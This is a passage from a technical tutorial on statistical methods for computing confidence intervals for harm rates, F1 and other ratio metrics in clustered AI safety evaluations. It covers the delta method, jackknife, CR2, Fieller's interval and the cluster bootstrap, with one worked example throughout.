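Economists derive the same variance from an intercept-only regression of the number of harmful completions in each conversation. The fitted intercept is R. Each conversation's residual is its count minus R, so the residuals in cluster i sum to yᵢ − R·xᵢ, which is dᵢ. The cluster-robust variance is the sum of the squared cluster totals divided by X², or Σdᵢ²/X².

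Summing the residuals within each cluster before squaring accounts for clustering. The squared sum contains the square of every residual in the cluster plus the products of all pairs. If conversations in a cluster are independent, the products average out to about zero and the ordinary variance remains. If they tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the variance grows. This method doesn't require estimating the intraclass correlation or assuming that it is the same in every cluster.

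Deng, Lu and Qin (2021) prove in *The Equivalence of the Delta Method and the Cluster-Robust Variance Estimator* that the two methods agree for experiments that assign whole clusters to a treatment or a control group. They also check the result on simulated data with K = 50 clusters in each group. The cluster-robust formula and the delta method both gave a variance of 0.001419918 when the delta calculation divided its sums of squares by K. With the usual divisor, K − 1, the delta method gave 0.001448896, which is 50/49 times as large, so the choice of divisor accounts for the whole difference.

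Most regression software includes the factor K/(K − 1). *When Can We Trust Cluster-Robust Inference?* (MacKinnon, 2026) gives the standard formula, which multiplies the variance by K(N − 1)/[(K − 1)(N − k)], where N is the number of observations and k the number of coefficients. An intercept-only regression has k = 1, so the multiplier reduces to K/(K − 1).

Miller's clustered standard error for accuracy is nearly the same, but it omits the factor K/(K − 1). It sums the products of all pairs of residuals within each cluster, including each residual with itself, and divides the square root of the total by the number of questions, which gives √Σd²/X. The omission lowers the standard error by at most 0.2% in Miller's tests, which have at least 250 clusters, but by 5% with ten clusters. Miller's formula would give the running example a standard error of 0.048 and an interval from 0.005 to 0.195,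 which excludes zero only because the factor is missing.

### A test with 1,000 clusters

In their 2018 guide, Deng and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data with clusters of very unequal size. A third of the clusters were small, with two observations on average and a success rate around 0.3. Half were medium, with five observations and a rate around 0.5, and the remaining sixth were large, with thirty observations and a rate around 0.8. They generated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 clusters each, with a true pooled ratio of 0.667, and compared the actual spread of each estimate with the average standard error from each method.

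| Method | Average estimate | Actual standard deviation | Average reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratio, observations treated as independent | 0.667 | 0.00895 | 0.00522 |
| Pooled ratio, delta method | 0.667 | 0.00895 | 0.00908 |
| Mixed-effects model | 0.547 | 0.00977 | 0.00956 |

The delta-method standard error was within 2% of the actual spread. The naive standard error was 42% too small, which implies coverage of about 75% for a nominal 95% interval.

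A mixed-effects model is a regression in which each cluster has its own baseline, drawn from a common distribution. Its standard error was also accurate, but its estimate was more than twelve standard errors below the pooled ratio. Deng and colleagues explain that the model weights clusters equally, so it estimates something close to the mean of cluster ratios. Strictly equal weights would give about 0.49 in this design. The model's estimate of 0.547 matches neither of the two ratios defined earlier. It lies between them, presumably because such models give somewhat more weight to large clusters, whose averages are less noisy. When Deng and colleagues reweighted the model's predictions by cluster size, the estimate rose to 0.662, but they found no easy way to compute its variance.

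These results support the formula for large samples with uneven clusters. They don't show how it performs with ten templates.

### The second-order bias

The tangent approximation treats R as correct on average. In small samples it is slightly off, because the errors in the numerator and the denominator are related. Keeping one more term of the expansion of 1/x̄ in the exact identity gives

Bias(R) ≈ (R·s²_x − s_xy) / (K·x̄²).

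For the running example this is (0.1 × 200 − 50)/4,000 = −0.0075, so R tends to come out too low.

Two swaps show why. Replacing cluster 10 with a copy of cluster 1 lowers R by 0.0625, as before. Replacing cluster 1 with a copy of cluster 10 raises R by 0.042, to 34/240 = 0.142. Both swaps change the sum of the residuals by 10, but R changes by different amounts because adding a harmful template also adds conversations, which makes the increase smaller, while removing one leaves fewer conversations, which makes the decrease larger. The bias is negative whenever large clusters have more harm per conversation, and positive when they have less.

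Since the bias is the expected estimate minus the truth, the correction has to subtract it:

0.10 − (−0.0075) = 0.1075.

The algorithm that Deng and colleagues recommend in the 2018 guide computes a "bias correction term" identical to the bias above, but adds it to the ratio instead of subtracting it. On the running example, it would return 0.0925, doubling the bias instead of removing it. *CARE* (2025), which estimates ratios for medical biomarkers, derives the same leading term and subtracts it, and Ma and colleagues also subtract the bias from their ratios of event rates. Code copied from the 2018 algorithm needs to subtract the term instead.

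The simulations in the guide would not have revealed the error, because with 20 Poisson observations per group, coverage was 93.7% with the bias term added and 93.2% without it. The bias in that design is positive, so adding it moves the interval further up. When the estimated ratio is too low, its interval also tends to be too short. The upward shift probably made some of those intervals cover the true ratio, even though it made the estimate more biased.

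The corrected interval for the running example is 0.007 to 0.208. The correction shifts the interval by only 15% of a standard error. With 40 similar clusters the shift would be about 7%, because the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/K and the standard error in proportion to 1/√K. The estimated bias is itself uncertain, and here it depends mostly on cluster 10. Ma and colleagues ignore this uncertainty by treating the correction as a constant and leaving the variance unchanged. For most safety reports it seems enough to compute the bias, check that it is small relative to the standard error, and report R uncorrected.

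### Precision, F1 and other functions of counts

For any metric that divides one total by another, a cluster's residual is its contribution to the numerator minus the metric times its contribution to the denominator. In the table, tp stands for true positives (harmful replies that a classifier flags), fp for false positives (safe replies that it flags), and fn for false negatives (harmful replies that it misses). F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, simplifies to 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where capitals denote totals.

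| Metric | Residual for one cluster | Total to divide by |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, P | tp − P(tp + fp) | all flagged replies |
| Recall, C | tp − C(tp + fn) | all harmful replies |
| F1, written F | 2tp − F(2tp + fp + fn) | 2TP + FP + FN |
| Attack success among finished tasks, S | successes among finished cases − S × finished cases | all finished cases |

A cluster that contributes nothing to either total has a residual of zero but still counts towards K, because it was part of the sample.

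Earlier work derived delta-method intervals for these metrics on unclustered data. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, treat versions of F1 for more than two categories, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) calculates the derivatives for ordinary F1. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give one formula that covers clustered data and any smooth function of the counts, including those that are not simple ratios.

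Their starting point is the confusion matrix, the table that counts each combination of predicted and true label. Let p be the list of shares in its cells, and let the metric be g(p). Cluster i supplies a list of cell counts Sᵢ from xᵢ observations. The calculation has three steps:

1. Subtract the expected counts from the actual ones, Uᵢ = Sᵢ − xᵢ·p.
2. Multiply each entry of Uᵢ by the slope of g with respect to that cell's share, and add the products. The result is a single number, dᵢ.
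3. Estimate the variance of the metric as Σd²/X², with X for the total number of observations.

For a plain ratio, this method gives the residuals in the table, up to scaling. For the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines all four cells under a square root, only the slopes in the second step change, and software can compute them numerically. The K/(K − 1) factor is missing again, so an analyst with few clusters should restore it.

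Hong and colleagues applied the formula to a classifier that recognises activities such as walking and sitting from smartphone sensors. They tested whether its average F1 across activities exceeded an illustrative benchmark of 0.755. On test data from 25 people, it scored 0.774. With each person as a cluster, the standard error was 0.020 and the p-value 0.18, so the data did not show that the classifier beat the benchmark. Treating the readings as independent gave a standard error of 0.004, a fifth as large, and a p-value below 0.001.

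The same method covers a harm rate corrected for a judge's mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the estimate

(p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1),

where p is the share of replies the judge flags, q₀ the share of safe replies it passes and q₁ the share of harmful replies it flags. Its delta-method variance has one term for each of these three quantities, all divided by (q₀ + q₁ − 1)². At the error rates reported for the MLCommons jailbreak judges, q₀ = 0.621 and q₁ = 0.836, so this denominator is only 0.457 and the correction multiplies the standard error of p by 2.2.

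Suppose the true harm rate is 5%, the judge grades 1,000 independent replies, and humans label 200 safe and 200 harmful replies to measure the judge's errors. The corrected rate has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points, larger than the rate itself. About four-fifths of its variance comes from uncertainty in q₀. With clustered prompts, the formula's first term should be the cluster-robust variance of p. The formula also assumes that the human-labelled replies are independent of the test replies, which is doubtful if both come from the same templates.

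Improving the variance estimate doesn't remove bias from the point estimate. *OSCAR* (2026), which ranks AI systems from judges' comparisons of their answers, clusters the judgments by prompt and uses the delta method for its intervals. It notes that these intervals allow for dependence within prompts but are centred in the wrong place if the ranking model ignores the order in which the judge saw the answers.

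### Comparing two models on the same clusters

Developers often want to know whether one model is safer than another. If both face the same templates, the linearised residuals make it easy to allow for the variation that cancels in the difference. Compute the residuals for each model separately, divide each set by that model's total number of conversations, and subtract cluster by cluster:

Var(R_A − R_B) ≈ [K/(K − 1)] · Σ(d_A/X_A − d_B/X_B)².

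Model A is the model in the running example. Suppose model B, on the same 200 conversations, produces 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and 9 harmful completions in clusters 1 to 10. Its pooled ratio is 12/200 = 0.06, with a standard error of 0.034. Treating the two models' results as independent would give the difference between their ratios, 0.04, a standard error of √(0.051² + 0.034²) = 0.061 and a confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.16.

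Subtracting B's residuals from A's leaves −0.4 in each of the first four clusters and 0.6, −0.8, −0.8, 0.2, −0.6 and 3 in the remaining six. Their squares sum to 11.68, so the standard error is √(10/9 × 11.68)/200 = 0.018 and the interval is 0.005 to 0.075. Pairing cuts the standard error by 70%, because template 10 is hard for both models and most of its effect cancels.

The interval now excludes zero, but only narrowly. The difference is 2.22 standard errors, so a correction for the small number of clusters would bring zero back inside the interval.

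Miller's paired formula subtracts scores question by question. When both models answer exactly the same questions, this is equivalent to scaling each model's residuals separately, apart from a factor of K/(K − 1). Separate scaling also works when the denominators differ, for example when one agent finishes more tasks than another. If a cluster is missing for one model, its residual for that model is zero. Deng and colleagues use the same method to compare a metric between two weeks when some users appear in only one of them. They record an absent user's count and presence as zero, which lets them keep every user without modelling why some were absent.

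A developer may only need to show that a new model is not much worse than the old one. Hong and colleagues call this a noninferiority test. The developer fixes the largest acceptable increase in advance and checks whether the one-sided upper confidence limit for the difference stays below it. If A were the new model and the largest acceptable increase were 0.03, A would fail because the estimated increase is already 0.04.

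The variance formula can also be inverted to plan an evaluation. Suppose a developer expects a true harm rate of 0.10 and wants an 80% chance of showing, with a one-sided 5% test, that it is below 0.15. The number of templates needed is roughly

(1.645 + 0.842)² × s²_d / (x̄² × 0.05²),

where s²_d = 94/9 is the variance of the residuals. This comes to about 65 templates if new ones resemble the ten already tested. When Hong and colleagues checked their version by simulation, a target of 80% called for 71 clusters, and the test succeeded in 80.2% of samples. They had estimated the variance from a pilot of 2,000 clusters, though, and a pilot of ten could easily put the requirement far too low or too high.

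### Conditions for a valid interval

The derivation assumes that clusters are independent but allows any form of dependence within a cluster. MacKinnon calls the independence assumption crucial, because no amount of data corrects the standard error if the assumption fails. Templates adapted from the same published jailbreak would violate it, so the evaluator should merge them into one cluster.

The method also assumes many clusters, because both the variance estimate and the normal approximation need many independent residuals to be reliable. Ma and colleagues cite William Cochran's finding that this estimator can considerably underestimate the variance. The factor K/(K − 1) corrects only part of the shortfall.

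No single cluster should dominate the sum of squares. Hong and colleagues ensure this in their proof by capping cluster sizes, but a cluster of moderate size can still dominate because of its harm. In the running example, cluster 10 contributes 81 of the 94 units in the sum of squares, so the standard error mostly reflects one template. Hong and colleagues also assume that every observation has the same expected outcome whatever the size of its cluster, which is not true in the running example. The derivation above doesn't need this assumption because it treats each cluster's size and harm as drawn together from a population of templates.

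The residuals must also vary. If no conversation contains a harmful completion, R and every residual are zero, so the formula gives a standard error of zero. The resulting interval, 0 to 0, would imply certainty that the model is harmless.

Finally, the denominator has to be well away from zero, because a ratio curves sharply near zero and a linear approximation becomes inaccurate. To check this, one can divide the average cluster size by its standard error. In the running example this gives 20/4.47, or about 4.5, so a denominator near zero is very unlikely, but the approximation is already noticeably rough, as the swapped clusters showed. Denominators that count only finished tasks or flagged replies can be much closer to zero. Fieller's interval is safer for them because it doesn't treat the denominator as known.

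## Corrections for few clusters and an uncertain denominator

The standard error of 0.051 for the running example already includes one correction for the small number of clusters, the factor K/(K − 1). Without it, the standard error would be 0.048. This factor is sufficient only when all clusters have the same size, and here the sizes range from 10 to 50 conversations. The normal interval also uses a multiplier of 1.96, which treats the standard error as known exactly, and relies on a tangent approximation that works poorly when the denominator is uncertain.

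### Why residuals understate the variance

A linearised residual compares a cluster with a ratio that the cluster itself helped determine. In the running example, the clusters other than cluster 10 have 6 harmful completions in 150 conversations, a rate of 0.04. At that rate we would expect 2 harmful completions in cluster 10, but it has 14, an excess of 12. Including cluster 10 raises R to 0.10 and the expected number to 5, so the residual is only 9.

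To see this in general, let eᵢ = yᵢ − θxᵢ be a cluster's error, its residual around the true ratio. Let hᵢ = xᵢ/X be its share of the conversations, which statisticians call its leverage. Since R − θ is the sum of the errors divided by X,

dᵢ = eᵢ − hᵢ·Σe = (1 − hᵢ)·eᵢ − hᵢ·(sum of the other clusters' errors).

Each cluster pulls R towards itself, so its residual keeps only the fraction 1 − h of its own error. The other clusters' errors put back some of the lost variance, but usually not all of it. Suppose the conversations are independent with equal variance v, and treat the cluster sizes as fixed. The error of cluster i then has variance v·xᵢ, and the expected squared residual is

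v·xᵢ·(1 − hᵢ)² + hᵢ²·v·(X − xᵢ) = v·xᵢ·(1 − hᵢ).

The squared residual is too small by 5% for a cluster with 10 of the 200 conversations and by 25% for cluster 10. For the whole sample, the variance estimate is too small by a fraction Σh². With equal clusters this fraction is 1/K, and multiplying the estimate by K/(K − 1) corrects it exactly. In the running example Σh² is 0.145, compared with 0.1 for equal clusters, so the corrected variance is still 5% too low.

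Bell and McCaffrey (2002), in *Bias Reduction in Standard Errors for Linear Regression with Multi-Stage Samples*, prove the general result for regression. With independent errors of equal variance, the usual clustered variance estimate is too low on average unless every cluster contributes equally. They add that residuals within a cluster resemble each other less than the true errors do, so the estimate captures only part of the within-cluster correlation.

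### Rescaling the residuals

If the squared residual is too small by the factor 1 − h, dividing each residual by √(1 − h) corrects it. This is Bell and McCaffrey's estimator, now usually called CR2:

Var(R) ≈ Σ[dᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ)]/X².

The jackknife starts from a different idea. It leaves out each cluster in turn, recomputes the ratio and measures how much it changes. Write R₍₋ᵢ₎ for the ratio without cluster i. Then

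R − R₍₋ᵢ₎ = Y/X − (Y − yᵢ)/(X − xᵢ) = (yᵢ − R·xᵢ)/(X − xᵢ) = dᵢ/[X(1 − hᵢ)],

where Y is the total number of harmful completions. Leaving out a cluster is therefore equivalent to dividing its residual by 1 − h, which restores the full excess of 12 for cluster 10. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2023), in *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference*, prove the same identity for regressions with any number of coefficients. The jackknife variance, also called CR3 or CV₃, is

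Var(R) ≈ [(K − 1)/K] · Σ(R₍₋ᵢ₎ − R)².

| Cluster | h | d | d/√(1 − h) | d/(1 − h) | Ratio without the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4, each | 0.05 | −1 | −1.03 | −1.05 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.10 | −2 | −2.11 | −2.22 | 0.111 |
| 7 | 0.10 | −1 | −1.05 | −1.11 | 0.106 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 0.20 | −2 | −2.24 | −2.50 | 0.113 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 9 | 10.39 | 12.00 | 0.040 |
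| Sum of squares | | 94 | 122.8 | 160.9 | |

CR2 gives a standard error of √122.8/200 = 0.055, and the jackknife gives √(0.9 × 160.9)/200 = 0.060. Some versions of the jackknife omit the factor (K − 1)/K, which is 0.9 here, and would give 0.063. The factor makes the jackknife agree with the other two corrections when all clusters have the same size.

The leave-one-out ratios also provide a check on the bias. Their average is 0.0990. Subtracting R from this average and multiplying by K − 1 gives an estimated bias of −0.0088, close to the −0.0075 from the Taylor expansion.

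Bell and McCaffrey prove that, under independence, CR2 is unbiased and that the jackknife is too high on average unless clusters contribute equally. Cluster-robust variances are meant for conversations that are not independent, so the next table applies the same algebra to a second case, in which all conversations from the same template have the same error. It uses the ten cluster sizes of the running example and assumes that expected harm per conversation is the same in every cluster.

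| Estimator | Expected variance estimate, independent conversations | Expected variance estimate, identical errors within clusters |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86% of the true variance | 77% |
| K/(K − 1) | 95% | 85% |
| CR2 | 100% | 94% |
| Jackknife | 106% | 104% |

CR2 is closest to the truth in the first case and the jackknife in the second. Published recommendations also differ. *Small sample methods for cluster-robust variance estimation and hypothesis testing* (Pustejovsky and Tipton, 2016) reviews earlier simulations and concludes that CR2 performs best in small samples, even when its assumption of independence is wrong. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, concludes that the jackknife typically gives the most reliable tests, though it is sometimes too cautious. For a safety claim, an interval that is slightly too wide seems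 better than one that is slightly too narrow. The jackknife is also easier to program, since it needs only the metric and a loop over clusters.

Another advantage for ratios is that it recomputes the denominator each time, so it reflects some of the curvature that the tangent approximation ignores. *Variance Inference Beyond the Sandwich for Asymptotically Linear Estimators with Second-Order Remainders* (Li and Wu, 2026) analyses this effect for a broader class of estimators.

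All these corrections adjust for a cluster's size but not for its number of harmful completions. If template 10 had produced its 14 harmful completions in 10 conversations instead of 50, its leverage would have been about 0.06. The three standard errors would have been nearly equal, even though one template still accounted for most of the variance. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) describes a program, summclust, that reports each cluster's size and leverage alongside the jackknife results. An evaluator should also check the leave-one-out ratios. In the original example, dropping template 10 lowers the harm rate from 0.10 to 0.04, while dropping any other template changes it by at most 0.013.

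### t quantiles and degrees of freedom

The multiplier 1.96 would be right if the standard error were known. With few clusters, the standard error is only roughly estimated, and samples that underestimate it produce intervals that are too short. Student's t distribution allows for this. If the cluster errors are normal and the clusters have equal size, the error in R divided by its estimated standard error approximately follows a t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For ten clusters, the multiplier is 2.262.

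With the usual standard error of 0.051, the interval becomes −0.016 to 0.216. With the jackknife it is

0.10 ± 2.262 × 0.0602 = −0.036 to 0.236.

For the difference between models A and B, the normal interval is 0.005 to 0.075. Using a t distribution with 9 degrees of freedom widens it to −0.001 to 0.081, and adding the jackknife widens it to −0.007 to 0.087. Both corrected intervals include zero, so the ten templates are not enough to show that model B has the lower harm rate per conversation.

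K − 1 degrees of freedom is too many when clusters are unequal, because the variance estimate then depends mainly on the largest few. Bell and McCaffrey use an approximation due to Satterthwaite. It compares the variance estimate with a chi-squared variable, whose degrees of freedom equal twice its squared mean divided by its variance:

ν = 2 × (mean of the variance estimate)² / (variance of the variance estimate).

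The mean and variance on the right come from a working model of normal errors, because estimating them from the residuals made the tests far too cautious in Bell and McCaffrey's simulations. For a pooled ratio with CR2 and independent conversations, the formula reduces to

1/ν = Σhᵢ² + Σ hᵢ²hⱼ²/[(1 − hᵢ)(1 − hⱼ)],

where the second sum covers all ordered pairs of different clusters. Ten equal clusters give ν = 9. The running example gives 6.0, with a multiplier of 2.45. The CR2 interval is then −0.036 to 0.236, the same as the jackknife interval to three decimal places. The agreement is a coincidence, but it shows that the choice between the two standard errors can matter less than the choice of multiplier.

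The 6.0 degrees of freedom still depend on the working model. If ρ within templates is 0.1 instead of zero, the same calculation gives only 3.7, because the errors of larger clusters then vary much more than those of smaller ones. The CR2 interval would widen to roughly −0.06 to 0.26. Pustejovsky and Tipton report that Satterthwaite tests nearly always keep their error rate at or below the nominal level when they have more than 4 or 5 degrees of freedom, but not when they have fewer. An evaluation with ten unequal templates may therefore be too small for even the best of these corrections.

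More clusters help, but no number is safe for every design. MacKinnon and colleagues consider the usual standard error and K − 1 degrees of freedom fairly reliable with about 50 clusters of similar size and structure. They warn that when one or a few clusters are much larger than the rest, intervals can fall far short of their nominal coverage, however many clusters there are. They also use the jackknife to improve the wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates new samples by randomly changing the signs of residuals.

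A correction cannot supply information about templates missing from the sample. Qiu notes that CR2 and similar methods rely on the clusters present, and proposes estimating the variation from other data. In tests on GSM-Symbolic with ten templates and ten variants of each, the standard error that ignored clustering was about 3.4 percentage points. Qiu estimated ρ from a separate pilot, used it to calculate the design effect, and multiplied the standard error by the square root of that effect (2.77) to get 9.4 points. The scores actually varied by 9.2 points. A safety team that has already run a similar benchmark with many templates could do the same, provided ρ is about the same for the new templates as for the old ones.

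### Fieller's interval

Edgar Fieller's method avoids the tangent approximation. It tests every possible value of the ratio and keeps those that the data do not reject, instead of estimating the ratio's variance. His 1940 paper on the subject dealt with the standardisation of insulin, and *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) restates the general formula from his 1954 account.

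As in the delta method, ȳ − θx̄ is an average of K independent values with mean zero if θ is the true ratio. A t test on this average accepts θ if

(ȳ − θx̄)² ≤ t²·(s²_y − 2θ·s_xy + θ²·s²_x)/K.

This is a quadratic inequality in θ, and its two roots are the limits of the interval. If the pairs (x, y) are normally distributed, coverage is exactly 95%. The method needs no leverage correction, because the test uses the proposed θ instead of R, which is estimated from the same clusters and therefore fits them too closely.

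For the running example, ȳ = 2, x̄ = 20 and t² = 5.117. Substituting the variances and covariance from the delta method gives

297.7θ² − 28.83θ − 5.44 ≤ 0,

which holds from −0.095 to 0.192. This interval extends more than twice as far below the estimate as above it.

The direction is surprising, because the danger with these data is that another sample would contain more templates like template 10. At θ = 0.20, the expected number of harmful completions in template 10 is 10, so the observed 14 is only 4 too many. The variance of y − θx falls from 10.4 at θ = 0.10 to 6.4 at θ = 0.20, and the test statistic is −2.49, enough to reject 0.20. At θ = 0, the variance is 18.4 and the statistic is only 1.47, so the test does not reject a harm rate of zero even though the model produced 20 harmful completions. Fieller's method accounts for the uncertain denominator, but it still assumes that the average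 of y − θx is roughly normal, which is unlikely with ten clusters and one extreme template.

Fieller's interval is finite only if the coefficient of θ² is positive, which requires the average denominator to be more than t standard errors from zero. In the running example it is 4.47 standard errors from zero, above the required 2.26. Denominators that count only finished tasks may fail this condition. Suppose an agent finishes 1, 1 and 6 cases in three of ten clusters and none in the other seven, and the attack succeeds in 0, 1 and 3 of the finished cases. The success rate among finished cases is 4/8 = 0.50. The average denominator is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.59, so it is only 1.35 standard errors from zero. The usual delta-method interval with 9 degrees of freedom is 0.29 to 0.71, but Fieller's test rejects no value of θ, so its interval is the full range of possible shares, 0 to 1.

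Von Luxburg and Franz explain the possible outcomes with a picture. They plot the average denominator on the horizontal axis and the average numerator on the vertical axis, and draw a confidence ellipse around the observed point. The slope of a line through the origin is a ratio, and the confidence set contains the slopes of all such lines that meet the ellipse. If the ellipse doesn't touch the vertical axis, these slopes form a finite interval. If it crosses that axis but misses the origin, the set includes very large positive and negative ratios and excludes only a range in between. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line through the origin meets it, so the set includes every ratio.

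Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for experimental scientists, justifies infinite intervals with a theorem by Gleser and Hwang. When the denominator can be arbitrarily close to zero, any method that always produces finite intervals can have coverage far below the nominal level. Franz also describes a published experiment in which the denominator was only just significantly different from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498 for one ratio, while every other method gave a limit below 10. Franz also warns against reporting a ratio only when its Fieller interval is finite, because the coverage of the reported intervals can then be arbitrarily low. A team that publishes conditional attack rates should therefore decide in advance which ones to report.

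The simpler delta method is enough when the denominator is well measured. Based on simulations with normal data, Franz recommends it only if the standard error of the average denominator is less than a third of the average. In the running example, the standard error is 22% of the average.

### Coverage of Fieller and delta-method intervals

Deng and colleagues compared the two methods in a simulation. They drew n values for a treatment group and n for a control group, computed 95% intervals for the percentage change between the two means, and repeated this 10,000 times for each design. The percentage change is the ratio of the means minus one, so its intervals have the same coverage as the corresponding intervals for the ratio.

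| Distribution | n | Fieller coverage | Delta-method coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, means 1 and 1.1 | 20 | 95.6% | 94.2% |
| | 50 | 95.3% | 94.8% |
| | 200 | 95.1% | 94.9% |
| | 2,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Poisson, means 1 and 1.1 | 20 | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| | 50 | 94.8% | 94.5% |
| | 200 | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| | 2,000 | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| Yes or no, rates 0.5 and 0.6 | 20 | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| | 50 | 95.5% | 95.1% |
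| | 200 | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| | 2,000 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Fieller's method and the delta method both do well, and by n = 200 their results are practically the same. The small gap at n = 20 exaggerates the benefit of Fieller's method, because Deng and colleagues used t quantiles for Fieller's interval and normal quantiles for the delta method. In the normal design, the standard error of the denominator was only 2% of its mean, so uncertainty in the denominator mattered little and the difference in quantiles must explain nearly all of the gap.

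These results are too favourable to apply to a safety benchmark, because the observations were independent, the numerator and denominator came from separate groups, and none of the outcomes was rare. The Poisson design with n = 20 does match the running example in the relative standard error of its denominator, which is 22% in both. Coverage in that design was 93 to 94%, so the uncertain denominator is probably less of a problem for our ten templates than the skewed numerator.

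Moderate skewness may be harmless. When von Luxburg and Franz drew one of the two variables from an exponential distribution, which is strongly skewed, Fieller's intervals still performed well with 20 observations. But when the distributions were so heavy-tailed that their variance was infinite, the coverage of nominal 90% intervals fell below 20%. The numerator in that test had a long lower tail, whereas harm counts have a long upper tail, so the result suggests a risk for safety data but does not estimate its size.

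### Intervals on the log scale

To avoid negative limits, an analyst can compute the interval for log R and convert it back. The slope of the logarithm at R is 1/R, so the delta method gives

standard error of log R ≈ (standard error of R)/R = 0.0511/0.10 = 0.511.

Franz's version of the delta-method formula already contains this quantity as the relative standard error of the ratio. Adding and subtracting 1.96 × 0.511 on the log scale means multiplying and dividing R by e^1.00, or 2.72. The interval is

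0.10/2.72 to 0.10 × 2.72 = 0.037 to 0.272.

The log-scale interval stays positive and extends further upwards than downwards. This asymmetry is sensible when a few templates produce most of the harm, because many samples will contain too few of those templates and underestimate the rate. With the jackknife standard error and 9 degrees of freedom, the factor rises to 3.90 and the interval widens to 0.026–0.390. But the asymmetry comes from the logarithm, not the data, so the interval would have the same shape even if the residuals were symmetric or skewed the other way.

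The log scale also suits comparing two models by the ratio of their harm rates. Model A's rate is 0.10/0.06 = 1.67 times model B's. The standard error comes from dividing each model's residuals by its total harmful completions, taking the difference between the models in each cluster, and proceeding as before. It is 0.086 on the log scale, and with 9 degrees of freedom the interval for the ratio is 1.37 to 2.02. The jackknife standard error is 0.184, more than twice as large, and its interval is 1.10 to 2.53. The standard errors differ so much because the clusters' shares of harm now determine their leverage, and template 10 supplies 70% of model A's harm and 75% of model B's. Without that template, model A's rate would be twice model B's.

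Even the wider interval for the ratio excludes 1, whereas the interval for the difference in rates included zero. Both models fail mostly on the same templates, so the ratio varies less from sample to sample than the difference, which depends heavily on whether a template like the tenth is in the sample. A developer should choose between the two comparisons before seeing the results.

The log-scale interval becomes less reliable as harmful completions become scarce. If the ten templates had produced only one harmful completion, in cluster 5, the relative standard error would be 1.08 and the normal interval would run from 0.0006 to 0.041, a factor of about 8 on either side of the estimate. With no harmful completions, log R is undefined, so the method gives no interval.

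## The cluster bootstrap and its variants

The bootstrap replaces the variance formulas used so far with a simulation. It treats the clusters in the dataset as the whole population of templates, draws many new samples from them, and measures how much the ratio varies across the samples. The same code works for a harm rate, an F1 score or any other metric.

### The algorithm

For a dataset with K clusters, the cluster bootstrap has five steps:

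1. Draw K clusters at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Copy every conversation in each drawn cluster, including all repeated answers to the same prompt. A cluster drawn twice counts twice.
3. Add up the harmful completions and the conversations in the new dataset, and divide one total by the other to get a new ratio, R*.
4. Repeat the first three steps B times.
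5. Sort the B values of R*. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the percentile interval.

To compare two models, the analyst draws the clusters once for both, computes each model's ratio and records the difference.

The numerator and denominator must come from the same draw. Resampling them separately would lose the covariance between harm and cluster size. In the running example, this would make the variance (18.44 + 2)/4,000 and raise the standard error from 0.051 to 0.071. *World Models in Words* (2026), an audit of models that interpret images, avoids this mistake by recomputing both totals inside each resample.

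Resampling individual conversations is also wrong, because it assumes that they are independent. If no conversation in the running example had more than one harmful completion, this method would reproduce the naive standard error of 0.021. Template 10 supplies a quarter of the conversations, so the chance that a resample of 200 would include none from that template is 0.75²⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10²⁵. But a different team writing ten templates could easily have produced none like it. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) describes a tool for very large evaluations that resamples individual examples, so its intervals would be too narrow for prompts written from templates.

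Drawing whole clusters makes the number of conversations vary between resamples. In the running example, it can range from 100 to 500. MacKinnon and colleagues regard this variation as a weakness in regression because it makes the resamples less like the original sample. For a harm rate, it is partly an advantage, because a new set of templates would also produce a different number of conversations.

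### What resampling ten clusters can show

Each draw misses template 10 with probability 0.9, so 35% of resamples (0.9¹⁰) don't include it. The table shows how the ratio depends on the number of copies of template 10. For the last column, we assume that the other nine templates fill the remaining places in equal proportions.

| Copies of template 10 | Share of resamples | Typical ratio |
|---|---|---|
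| 0 | 34.9% | 0.04 |
| 1 | 38.7% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 19.4% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 5.7% | 0.18 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.20 |
| 5 or more | 0.2% | 0.22 or higher |

The interval therefore depends mainly on how often one template appears in the resamples. The probability that a resample omits a particular cluster rises toward 1/e, or about 37%, as the number of clusters K grows, so adding clusters doesn't make omission less likely. More clusters help only if each one then has less influence on the estimate.

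Ten clusters allow at most 92,378 distinct resamples, ignoring order. Four clusters in the running example are identical, so there are only 8,008, which is few enough to calculate the distribution of R* exactly. Its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are 3/140 and 48/260, so the percentile interval is 0.021 to 0.185.

This interval is narrower than the normal one, −0.0002 to 0.200, which is already too narrow with only ten clusters. The bootstrap variance lacks the factor K/(K − 1), and the percentile interval has no t multiplier. Each extra copy of template 10 also adds 50 conversations, which limits how far the ratio can rise. The percentile interval does not go below zero, the ratio's lower bound, but its upper limit is probably too low. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a simple alternative that takes only the standard deviation of R* from the bootstrap and multiplies it by a t quantile with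 K − 1 degrees of freedom.

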